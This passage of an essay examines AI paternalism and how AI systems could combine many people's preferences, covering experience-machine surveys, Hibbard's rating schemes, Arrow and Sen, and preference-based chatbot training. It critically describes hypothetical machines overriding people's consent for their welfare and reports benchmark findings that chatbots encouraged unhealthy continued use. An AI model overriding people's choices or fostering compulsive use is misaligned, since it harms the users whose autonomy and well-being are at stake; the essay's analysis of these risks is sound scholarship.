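In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that the pills might be far more fun than science and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody really makes it and somebody enjoys it. He wouldn't value a screensaver making beautiful pictures in a room that nobody ever entered.

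A hedonist can say that Yudkowsky must value real discoveries because they make him happy. Yudkowsky answers that an act can have a result without being done only for that result. If he takes an ibuprofen while writing, it relieves his headache, but that relief needn't be his only reason for taking it, or even the main one. He also cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts or because an unseen "puppet master" arranged it for them, even if they would never know the difference.

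Neither argument defends letting people choose for themselves. In a 1989 passage, Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not someone wants it, and Yudkowsky says he would be disturbed if people retreated into simulated worlds. A machine that had these values but ignored people's refusals might force contented people out of their tanks, which would be as paternalistic as putting them in.

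### Reversing the choice

If people refuse the experience machine because they value reality, they should want to leave it when they learn they are already inside. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates to imagine a visitor telling them that their whole life had been a simulation and offering to unplug them. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

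De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. He repeats this argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. His students advised a fictional stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Rowland then changed the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers returned to people's choices for themselves and varied what had happened to their families and friends.

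| Scenario | Participants | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| Already inside, real life is prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| Already inside, real life is wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online | 10% |
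| Choosing for oneself, 2018 version | 140 online | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines of their own | 101 online | 68% |

The prison result shows very little, since someone could value reality highly and still not want to go to prison. Monaco is a better test, but with only 24 students, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't give his students Nozick's original question, so the comparison with 16% depends on Weijers's students being similar.

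Status quo bias seems to explain only part of the change. In his 2018 slides, Weijers divides the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the first version of Boris into three parts. He attributes 16 points to clearing up distractions in the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to Boris having already spent half his life in a machine. The jump from 42% to 68% suggests that many people stay in reality for the sake of particular people, and preferring a real husband to a more charming simulated one is hardly a bias.

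Rowland's result looks bad for hedonism, because a hedonist should regard Boris's two lives as equally good, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers it a serious flaw that nobody could answer "equally good". But people who thought the lives equal would presumably have split fairly evenly between the two answers, and Rowland reports that only one of the 73 gave an explanation of that kind. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer hedonists a better reply. They suspect that people prefer the real life because it does some good for others, which is a moral reason to prefer it but doesn't make it better for Boris.

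So the experiments make hedonism more defensible than Nozick's readers used to think, though they don't show that it is true. People may instead think that reality is good for them but that a large enough gain in pleasure is worth more, and Rowland argues that this explains the results well.

The 12 points that came from choosing for a stranger are a reason to worry about a machine that decides for others. People were more willing to put Boris in a tank than to get in themselves. Perhaps they were less biased about his life than about their own, or perhaps they more easily overlooked what a stranger would miss. A machine trained on their advice to strangers would give people more pleasure and less reality than they choose for themselves.

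### From "good for you" to "done to you"

Even if life in the tank were best for everybody, that would justify putting people there only if benefiting someone were always enough to justify what is done to her. Dworkin finds this idea very implausible because it ignores how the benefit is brought about. If a sleeping visitor's appendix is about to burst, a surgeon who removes it still does something wrong when the visitor would have refused the operation even with full knowledge of the risk.

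A common argument against paternalism is that interference usually does more harm than good, because officials know less about people's lives than those people do. This argument gets weaker as machines get better at predicting people. An AI that has watched the novelist for years might predict her moods more accurately than she can, so if her right to refuse depended on her being the better judge, she would eventually lose it.

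One could make autonomy part of well-being, so that overriding someone's choice counts as a loss to her. But a machine that adds everything up will still override her when the gain is large enough. Suppose a tank that gives her pleasure would add 10 units a day for 10,000 days, and forcing her into it subtracts 50,000 units for lost autonomy. The net gain is 50,000 units, so the machine puts her in. If the designers make the penalty enormous, the machine may force one person into a tank to stop her from forcing two others. A machine that aims at long-run autonomy could also override people's choices. Mill argued that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A machine that followed the same reasoning could lock someone up to keep her away from drugs that would damage her ability to choose.

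A rule limiting what the machine itself may do avoids much of this. If the machine must not act on a competent adult's body or mind without her consent, no amount of pleasure justifies doing so. One drawback is that some people will refuse treatment and regret it. The rule must also cover emergencies, when nobody can ask for consent.

A machine that needs people's consent also has a reason to influence them to give it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called their approach to influencing choices "libertarian paternalism". A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option or making one much more expensive, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level or an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein point out that some food has to be at eye level, so no arrangement is neutral. A chatbot can't be neutral either, because it has to mention one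 option first.

Nudges are supposed to help people reach their own goals and to be easy to avoid, like the arrangement of food on a cafeteria shelf. A message written for one woman by a machine that has learned which arguments she finds hardest to resist may not be easy to avoid, even though it forbids nothing. Sunstein wants officials to disclose their nudges, and there is some evidence that nudges can still work when disclosed. In research on end-of-life care, a default option had just as much influence when people knew that somebody had chosen it for its effect.

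Asking people whether a nudge is manipulative is a less reliable safeguard. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the political left approved of nudges illustrated with liberal aims and opposed nudges illustrated with conservative ones, while those on the right did the reverse. A machine that learned what "manipulation" means from such answers might mostly learn which causes people like.

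### Can people consent to a higher set-point?

Pearce has an attractive answer to Nozick. His "gradients of bliss" would raise people's hedonic set-points without putting anyone in a tank. People would keep their spouses, religions and football teams, and would still prefer what they prefer now. They would enjoy their own lives more, so nobody would have to accept anyone else's idea of a good life.

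The closest survey evidence is encouraging for Pearce. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill, the share of people in favour rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so they give up less contact with reality. They may still lose the fit between their feelings and events, which some people care about a great deal. A widow may not want to feel wonderful in the week of her husband's funeral, even if she would feel less wonderful than in other weeks. The treatment could preserve her preferences among funerals, hymns and visitors, but not her preference for grieving as people grieve now.

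Pearce's proposal isn't paternalistic, though, if a well-informed adult chooses it, and it would be paternalistic to stop her. The best arrangement would be a temporary trial in which people live with a higher set-point for a few months, return to their old one, and then decide. Their agreement would count for more then than during the treatment, when it could be an effect of the treatment itself. Even then, an adult might agree only because employers had begun to prefer cheerful staff.

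Pearce wants prospective parents to use genetic screening, and eventually editing, to give their children higher happiness set-points and less sensitivity to pain. Future children can't consent to this. Pearce replies that every child is already an untested genetic experiment, and that children don't consent to inheriting depression either. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ordinary reproduction respects the child's wishes, but it doesn't show that parents may choose whatever they like.

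Feinberg's idea of a child's "right to an open future" gives a more useful test. Parents should avoid closing off choices the child could otherwise make as an adult. Severe depression closes off many choices, so preventing it passes easily. A modestly higher set-point probably passes too. Making someone unable to feel misery at all is harder to justify, because she couldn't find out what she was missing, and her satisfaction with the decision would be no better evidence than the novelist's gratitude.

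Animals can't consent either, and Pearce compares them with small children. Adults give a toddler a painkiller without her consent. The comparison supports treating an injured zebra, which shows clearly enough that it wants the pain to stop. Pearce also hopes that people will one day redesign predators so that they no longer kill. This would mainly benefit the prey, so it isn't paternalism and needs a different justification. That justification would be closer to the one for restraining a violent person, though a lion isn't responsible for what it does.

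Voluntary treatment also fits badly with Pearce's ultimate aim of abolishing suffering, because one competent adult who refuses will prevent the machine from achieving it. Pearce presents recalibration as an offer, but he puts reducing suffering above everything else in his ethics. A machine that took this priority literally would respect that person's refusal only if overriding it caused more suffering than it prevented.

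### Idealised preferences and the "real" self

Preference theory looks safer because it starts from what the person wants, but it loses much of this advantage once the machine replaces her actual preferences with idealised ones. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes two kinds of paternalism. The internal kind judges someone mistaken by a standard within her own point of view, which includes her "true" or "ideal" self, while the external kind uses a standard wholly outside it. An internal paternalist can therefore claim to be carrying out her deeper wishes. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know people's "real" selves can ignore or oppress actual people in the name of those selves.

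Somebody also has to decide what the idealising process includes. Should the novelist know how few copies most novels sell? Should the machine remove her envy of a more successful friend, which is unattractive but motivates her to write each morning? The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. His test doesn't specify which facts are relevant, and it might rule out some harmless pleasures, such as eating sausages, if people were vividly shown how sausages are made.

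Ten yes-or-no decisions of this kind produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the novelist. If 600 would take the pill and 424 would refuse it, the designers can get either answer by choosing which version to consult. If they ask the real novelist to decide, they are relying again on the preferences they were trying to improve.

Idealisation can also make strong paternalism look like weak paternalism. A strong paternalist who tells the novelist that her goal is wrong admits to a disagreement about values. A machine can instead claim that she wants the book only because she hasn't fully imagined life without it, which turns her goal into a factual mistake. This method might count almost any difference in values as a failure of information or imagination. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition reduces the risk by letting disagreement block action more easily than agreement authorises it, but the machine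 must still work out who would disagree.

The danger is much smaller if the machine uses idealised preferences to give advice. It could tell the novelist what it thinks she would conclude after reflection, and explain why. If she is persuaded, her actual preference has changed for reasons she can inspect. Otherwise, she can ignore the advice. People can also authorise interference in advance. She might ask the machine to cut off her internet every morning until noon, even if she begs for it at ten. This resembles the scheme in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to their pensions. Such interference isn't paternalistic as long as the instructions are really hers.

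### A vote is not a veto

Hibbard's later design avoids some of these problems by having models of people as they are now, rather than idealised versions of them, rate possible futures. If the novelist were the only person counted, her low rating for the pill would usually protect her.

But everyone rates everyone's future, including hers. Suppose 999 well-meaning neighbours think she looks exhausted, and rate a future in which she takes the pill at 0.6 and one in which she finishes the book at 0.5. She rates the same futures at 0 and 1. The average rating is 0.599 for the pill and 0.5005 for the book, so the machine drugs her. None of the neighbours dislikes her or gains anything from this, but their mild opinions about what is good for her outweigh her own strong preference.

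Hibbard argues in his book that utility functions can express the preferences that rules define, so he could add a rule that only the novelist's rating counts for decisions that affect only her. He would then need to say which decisions those are, since what she does also affects her sister, who will worry about her, and her publisher, who is waiting for the manuscript. Or he could give her a veto over anything the machine does to her body or mind. This would be simpler and would protect her even from a majority with accurate views about her happiness, but he would have to give up the idea that one combined score should settle everything.

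### How developers draw the line

In the first chapter of his book, Hibbard imagined a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to. Its central AI understands society so much better than the chief executive does that he gives up and tells it to maximise profits. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to such companions, and their makers have published accounts of what the systems should aim for.

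In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return, as a sign that the product is useful, but people may also return out of compulsion. The company added reminders to take a break during long sessions, which are ordinary nudges. It also said that if someone asks whether to leave their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. This protects them from confident advice based on one side of the story, but it is slightly paternalistic if they have already thought it through and want a second opinion.

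OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Under its 2025 versions, the assistant should briefly point out when a user's actions seem to conflict with her stated goals, then respect her final decision. It must not steer her towards an agenda of its own. This is close to Feinberg's position, and it relies on the user's stated goals rather than on a judgement about what her goals ought to be. The rules are stricter when someone seems to be in immediate danger.

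Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, unless there are signs of risk.

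The constitution's account of dependence also uses idealised preferences. Relying on Claude is fine if the user would endorse it on reflection, so someone who just wants working code needn't sit through a programming lesson. This is a fairly safe use of the idea, because if Claude misjudges, the user gets an unwanted lesson or misses one they would have wanted. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Unlike Sunstein's call for public disclosure of policies, this test applies to each conversation, but Claude has to apply it to itself.

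Companies have to decide what to do when users don't want protection. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Some users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that the company was treating adults like children. The change is plausibly soft paternalism, since someone in acute distress may not be choosing freely, but it stays soft only if the user can switch back once she has calmed down. OpenAI also said that month that it would estimate users' ages and, when in doubt, give them the version for under-18s. Mill thought the burden of proof should differ for children and adults. Under this policy, an adult whom the system takes for a child has to prove her age to get the adult version.

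### Do assistants protect people, respect them, or neither?

These documents describe what companies want, but tests of 2025 models found that behaviour often fell short. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tested whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. This looks like a real trade-off, because a model that cares how someone's life goes has more reason to argue with them about it. But arguing openly isn't paternalism, and a test that penalises it may reward models for being indifferent to users' well-being.

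*HumaneBench*, released by the group Building Humane Technology in November 2025, tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The models did better when instructed to put well-being first. When instructed to disregard it, about two-thirds became actively harmful. Even with no special instructions, nearly all of them encouraged people who showed signs of unhealthy use to keep chatting, which neither protects well-being nor respects autonomy. Other AI models did much of the scoring, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the large effect of the instructions matters for the question of who decides, because businesses that build products on these models write instructions that their users may never see.

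*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Manon Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) examined financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew nothing about the user rated the safety of answers to highly vulnerable people at about 5 out of 7, while those who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers at about 3. Adding the details that people said they would normally mention didn't help significantly. To protect such a person, an assistant would have to ask her more questions or gather information she hasn't offered, and she may have good reasons for keeping it to herself.

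## Can many people's welfare be combined without a tyranny of the majority?

The novelist could refuse the pill if she had a veto over what a machine does to her body and mind, but that veto wouldn't help the machine decide which of two towns should get a new road. For decisions like this, the machine needs a rule for weighing some people's gains against others' losses. With a bad rule, it could sacrifice the same few people again and again.

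In 2005 Hibbard wanted machines to raise the happiness of the least happy people. He took the idea from John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who didn't know their own place in society would want to improve the position of the worst off. Hibbard wrote that this principle would avoid the tyranny of the majority, but ten years later, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he changed his mind and settled for a compromise that protects minorities less strictly.

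### The average, the lowest rating and a compromise

In the 2015 design, models of people as they are now rate each possible future from 0 to 1. Suppose *N* people give a future the ratings *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. Hibbard considers three ways to turn these ratings into one score:

- the average, (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u_N*)/*N*
- the lowest rating that anyone gives
- an adjusted average, (*f*(*u*₁) + *f*(*u*₂) + … + *f*(*u_N*))/*N*, where *f* is a curve that keeps rising, but ever more slowly

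With the adjusted average, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds more to the score than raising someone else's from 0.8 to 0.9. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare. Hibbard's 2006 condition about giving unhappiness extra weight was a vaguer version of the same idea.

He rejected the lowest-rating rule partly because he thought it politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members. The rule also fails if one inconsolable person rates every future 0. The lowest rating is then 0 whatever the machine does, so the rule gives the machine no reason to help anyone else or to avoid harming them. Similarly, if a dead person counts as 0, one death fixes the score at 0, but leaving the dead out brings back the incentive to let unhappy people die. With the adjusted average, a single 0 lowers the score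 but doesn't stop the machine from improving other people's lives.

Hibbard says that the adjusted average protects minorities, and that the level of protection depends on *f*. He doesn't choose a particular *f*. One simple candidate is

*f*(*u*) = ln(1 + *ku*)/ln(1 + *k*),

where a larger *k* gives more weight to low ratings. Suppose all 100 people in a village rate their situation 0.6. A proposed policy would lift 90 of them to 0.7 and drop the other ten to 0.1.

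| Rule | Score now | Score with the policy | Does the machine adopt it? | Winners needed to offset one loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.600 | 0.640 | Yes | 5 |
| Adjusted average, *k* = 5 | 0.774 | 0.778 | Yes | 8.3 |
| Adjusted average, *k* = 20 | 0.842 | 0.837 | No | 10.2 |
| Lowest rating | 0.6 | 0.1 | No | No number is enough |

The answer changes when *k* is about 7.7. An engineer can't tell from the ratings whether *k* should be above or below that, so choosing it is a moral decision, though it looks like a technical one. Picking 5 means deciding that a small gain for 90 people justifies a very large loss for ten.

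Raising *k* protects minorities only up to a point. However high the engineer sets it, 12 winners are enough to offset one loser in this example, so the machine would adopt the policy if it harmed seven people and helped the other 93. A different curve, *f*(*u*) = (1 − e^(−20*u*))/(1 − e^(−20)), also meets Hibbard's conditions but would require about 25,000 winners to offset each loser. Both designs would "protect minorities" in Hibbard's sense, but a small minority would be much safer under the second.

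### Does a 0-to-1 scale treat people equally?

Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists" for adding different people's values. But he argues that a machine unable to combine them could serve only one person, who would then be a dictator. He proposes limiting everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1, which he compares to "one person, one vote".

The limit stops anyone from gaining influence by claiming that their wishes matter a million times more than other people's. But it doesn't make people's ratings comparable. Suppose the residents of a block of flats can afford either a lift or a fountain. A woman in a wheelchair rates the lift 1 and the fountain 0, and a neighbour who loves fountains does the opposite. Their ratings cancel out, even though she can hardly leave her flat without the lift. By giving the ratings equal weight, the designers have assumed that both residents have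 the same amount at stake.

Hibbard could reply that his machine also has people rate famines and wars, so a sensible neighbour would save the 0 for those and rate both futures in the flats somewhere near 0.7. That would help, but it relies on people using the scale in the same way, and someone who exaggerates still gains influence. Replacing the neighbour with an accurate model of him doesn't prevent this, because if he exaggerates, the model's ratings will be exaggerated too.

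Differences in how people use the scale matter more under the adjusted average. With *k* = 20, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts about three times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Hibbard wants this extra weight if the person at 0.2 is worse off, but that person may just be a stricter judge.

### What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

One could try to avoid comparing people's welfare by asking people only to rank their options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule for combining these rankings that meets certain conditions makes one person a dictator. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The rule should work for any set of individual rankings and produce a complete and consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should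 too. The group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is about combining rankings, so it does not show that people's values can never be combined fairly. Averaging ratings from 0 to 1 meets his conditions without a dictator, because ratings record how strongly people feel. That information helps only if one person's 0.1 is worth as much as another's. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that if such comparisons between people are meaningless, the impossibility still holds even when everyone supplies numbers. Hibbard can therefore avoid the theorem only by relying on a comparison for which he says there is no rigorous basis.

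The theorem also has little bearing on how minorities fare. Arrow's ban on dictators rules out only a single person who always gets their way, so it still allows a permanent majority of 51% who always get theirs.

Most rules for combining rankings give up the condition that C shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Many rules then remain, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

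| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven, so the results form a cycle. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

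### Wishes about how other people live

People may give a future a low rating because of what happens to them in it, or because they disapprove of how others live in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences of the second kind external preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagined a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim prefer the pool because they think theatre is immoral. If the town counts their preferences, theatregoers lose influence because others disapprove of what they enjoy. Dworkin thought this defeated the purpose of counting everyone equally.

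Hibbard's ratings include external preferences. Suppose 97 people in a town mildly dislike a temple that is extremely important to the other three. The 97 rate the future 0.60 with the temple and 0.63 without it, and the three believers rate it 0.7 with the temple and 0.2 without. Closing the temple raises the average from 0.603 to 0.617, and also raises the adjusted average with *k* = 20. Of Hibbard's rules, only the one based on the lowest rating would reliably keep the temple open.

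If the machine ignored external preferences, it would count the 97 as indifferent and the temple would stay. But a neighbour may dislike both the religion and the traffic, without knowing how much each affects her rating. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often hard to separate. Ignoring external preferences would also exclude kind ones, such as a rich person's wish that nobody should go hungry.

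In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion, which would leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill between people, and he thought goodwill gives nobody a reason to help satisfy someone's hostility. A mother's wishes for her child would still count, and so would the neighbours' wish to close the temple, if they sincerely thought it endangered the believers' souls. A machine using Harsanyi's test would have to judge people's motives, which people often misrepresent to justify bad wishes.

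Wishes about other people can cause trouble even when nobody is in a minority. In 1970 Sen imagined a prude and a libertine with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, because it would do him good, and would next prefer to read it himself. Their ratings on Hibbard's scale might be:

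| Future | Prude | Libertine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The libertine reads it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three of Hibbard's rules make the prude read the book. If each man may decide for himself what he reads, then "nobody reads it" should rank above "the prude reads it", and "the libertine reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "the prude reads it" to "the libertine reads it", so the ranking goes in a circle. Sen's more general conclusion, known as the liberal paradox, is that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also give people even this small amount of control over their own lives.

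The two men could agree that the prude will read the book if the libertine leaves it alone. The bargain would be odd but harmless, because either could refuse it. A machine that maximised their ratings would impose the same result without their consent. If it counted only each man's wishes about his own reading, it would give the book to the libertine.

### Cruel pleasures and the utility monster

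A machine that counted only happiness would ignore disapproval that didn't affect anyone's mood. If the 97 neighbours rarely thought about the temple, their opinion of it would hardly matter. But if they felt angry whenever they passed it, their anger would count, which would give people a reason to be easily offended. The machine could satisfy everyone by hiding the temple. It could also make the neighbours more tolerant or the three believers less devout, and changing the believers would probably be easier because there are fewer of them.

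Happiness also includes cruel pleasures. If 50,000 spectators each get one unit of pleasure from watching a man's death, and he loses 10,000 units, the total rises by 40,000. A hedonist can answer that a football match would entertain the crowd without killing anyone, and that encouraging cruelty does harm later. These are good practical reasons against the killing, but they don't apply if the crowd enjoys watching a killing far more than football and the AI can prevent the later harm. A hedonist who still wants to exclude the spectators' pleasure needs some standard other than how it feels.

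In the book that introduced the experience machine, Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If a loaf of bread gives the monster 100 units of happiness and anyone else one unit, a machine that maximises the total will give the monster all the bread. Hibbard's scale prevents this, because the monster can't rate a future higher than 1. But a million beings whose ratings stay within the scale could still outweigh a smaller population. In 2021 Carl Shulman and Bostrom warned that digital minds might have strong claims on resources because they could feel more than people or multiply very quickly. Hibbard's machine would add new beings to its list only if those already on it agreed. This would slow a takeover by fast-multiplying minds, but it would also let existing members exclude beings that deserve to count.

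Pearce's priority for suffering would stop the machine from killing the man for the crowd's enjoyment. But if the machine adds up suffering, that priority wouldn't protect a minority when other people's pain totals more than theirs. Eleven people with headaches at −1 each would outweigh a child in agony at −10.

### Rights as limits

Ratings don't show what caused a loss. The ten villagers whose ratings fell from 0.6 to 0.1 may have lost their homes to a mob, or they may have run a cartel that can no longer overcharge everyone else. Any rule that uses only the ratings treats the two cases alike.

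Rights distinguish between them. Nozick regarded rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain, and Dworkin described them as trumps. A machine could discard every plan that violated someone's rights, then choose the plan with the best score from the rest. A right to worship would protect the temple whatever the value of *k*, and whether the machine measured preferences or happiness.

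Rawls also put his principle of equal basic liberties ahead of his principle about helping the worst off, which applies mainly to economic and social inequalities. Hibbard describes both principles in his book, but his formulas include only the one about the worst off. If he had followed Rawls more closely, he would have included some rights.

One of his reasons to avoid written rights was that they would be ambiguous, like the laws for machines he had rejected in 2001. He also thought that human judges might not represent everyone fairly and couldn't settle every unclear case in the futures a machine considers. He suggested that the general population is arguably more trustworthy than rules whose meaning depends on a few people. But he also pointed out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, and that slavery continued in the United States for most of a century after the constitution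 established a democracy there.

Majority rule was not the only problem in these examples. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. The American constitution protected slavery, and enslaved people had no vote, even in South Carolina and Mississippi, where they outnumbered free people by 1860. A machine that counted everybody's ratings would have done better in that respect, but it would also need some way to protect groups that really are outnumbered.

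Hibbard's worry about the number of unclear cases is less serious now that a language model can apply a written principle to millions of them. Developers do this in constitutional AI, a training method in which a model evaluates possible answers against a list of principles. The model, rather than a judge, then resolves the ambiguities, so somebody has to check its interpretations. Conitzer and colleagues also ask how a diverse population should agree on the list.

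Absolute rights can be too strict. A right to free movement might prevent a machine from quarantining one person to save thousands. Many people would accept an exception above some threshold, but choosing the threshold is much like choosing *k*. Computer scientists have given such limits relatively little attention. Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) reviewed 60 papers and found much more discussion of utilitarianism than of principles such as "do no harm".

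### How does chatbot training handle disagreement?

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback also combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, and poorer students miss information they need.

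Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and each lose one unit of welfare from reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain 50 units. Mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but would lose a majority vote by 80% to 20%. The chatbot's reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer without information about who is poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context".

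They proved that when raters differ in hidden ways, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score. If the 23 voters were raters and A, B and C were answers, the chatbot would learn to favour C, although only six voters put C first and 13 prefer B to C.

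A Borda count differs from majority rule. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that divide them, and critics think this makes it favour bland ones. Favouring widely acceptable answers can protect a minority from an answer it hates, but it also works against an answer that only a minority needs, like the one about grants. Many developers move closer to majority rule by recording only the majority's choice when raters disagree, which removes the minority's votes before training starts.

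The result of a Borda count can also depend on how many versions of an answer the raters see. Suppose someone adds a slightly clumsier version of A, and all 23 people rank it just below the original. If an answer gets one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, A now gets 43 points, C gets 40 and B gets 35. A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

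The set of answers offered to raters can also hide disagreement, because raters who see only similar answers cannot vote for something different. In 2025 Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make such decisions deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' views. They suggest choosing raters who represent the people the system will affect, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies, or letting those people elect representatives. Raters could give scores or ranges instead of only picking the best answer, and the chatbot could present several answers when people disagree. Better sampling would help the college chatbot, since the company asked only its own customers. But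 if a fifth of all students need the grants, a perfectly representative sample will still vote against mentioning them.

### What simple comparisons can't show

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average welfare from comparisons alone. If poor students gained two units instead of 50, the Pell Grant votes would be the same, but mentioning the grants would lower average welfare. Ratings would distinguish the two cases, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which is essentially the utility monster problem.

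Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much welfare this missing information can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average welfare divided by the average that the trained system achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. If everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, the best distortion that any method can guarantee is about

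(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, and 5 when β is 10. Surprisingly, the guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them between options she likes about equally, so the pattern of mistakes shows how strong people's preferences are. If everyone always picked the option they preferred, that information would disappear.

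When β is large, standard training can do about twice as badly as this limit, or worse. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, instead of giving every answer a score. For the 23 voters, the mixture gives answer A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Standard training would favour C, which the mixture uses least.

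But even with a distortion of 1, the system would only maximise average welfare, which in the village means sacrificing ten people. To protect them, it would need to know more about how welfare is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about the worse-off half should prefer the first answer. One comparison per person can't reliably identify such cases, because a population that doesn't care either way and one split evenly between strong opposing views both produce a 50–50 vote. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify them.

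### Protecting groups and personalising answers

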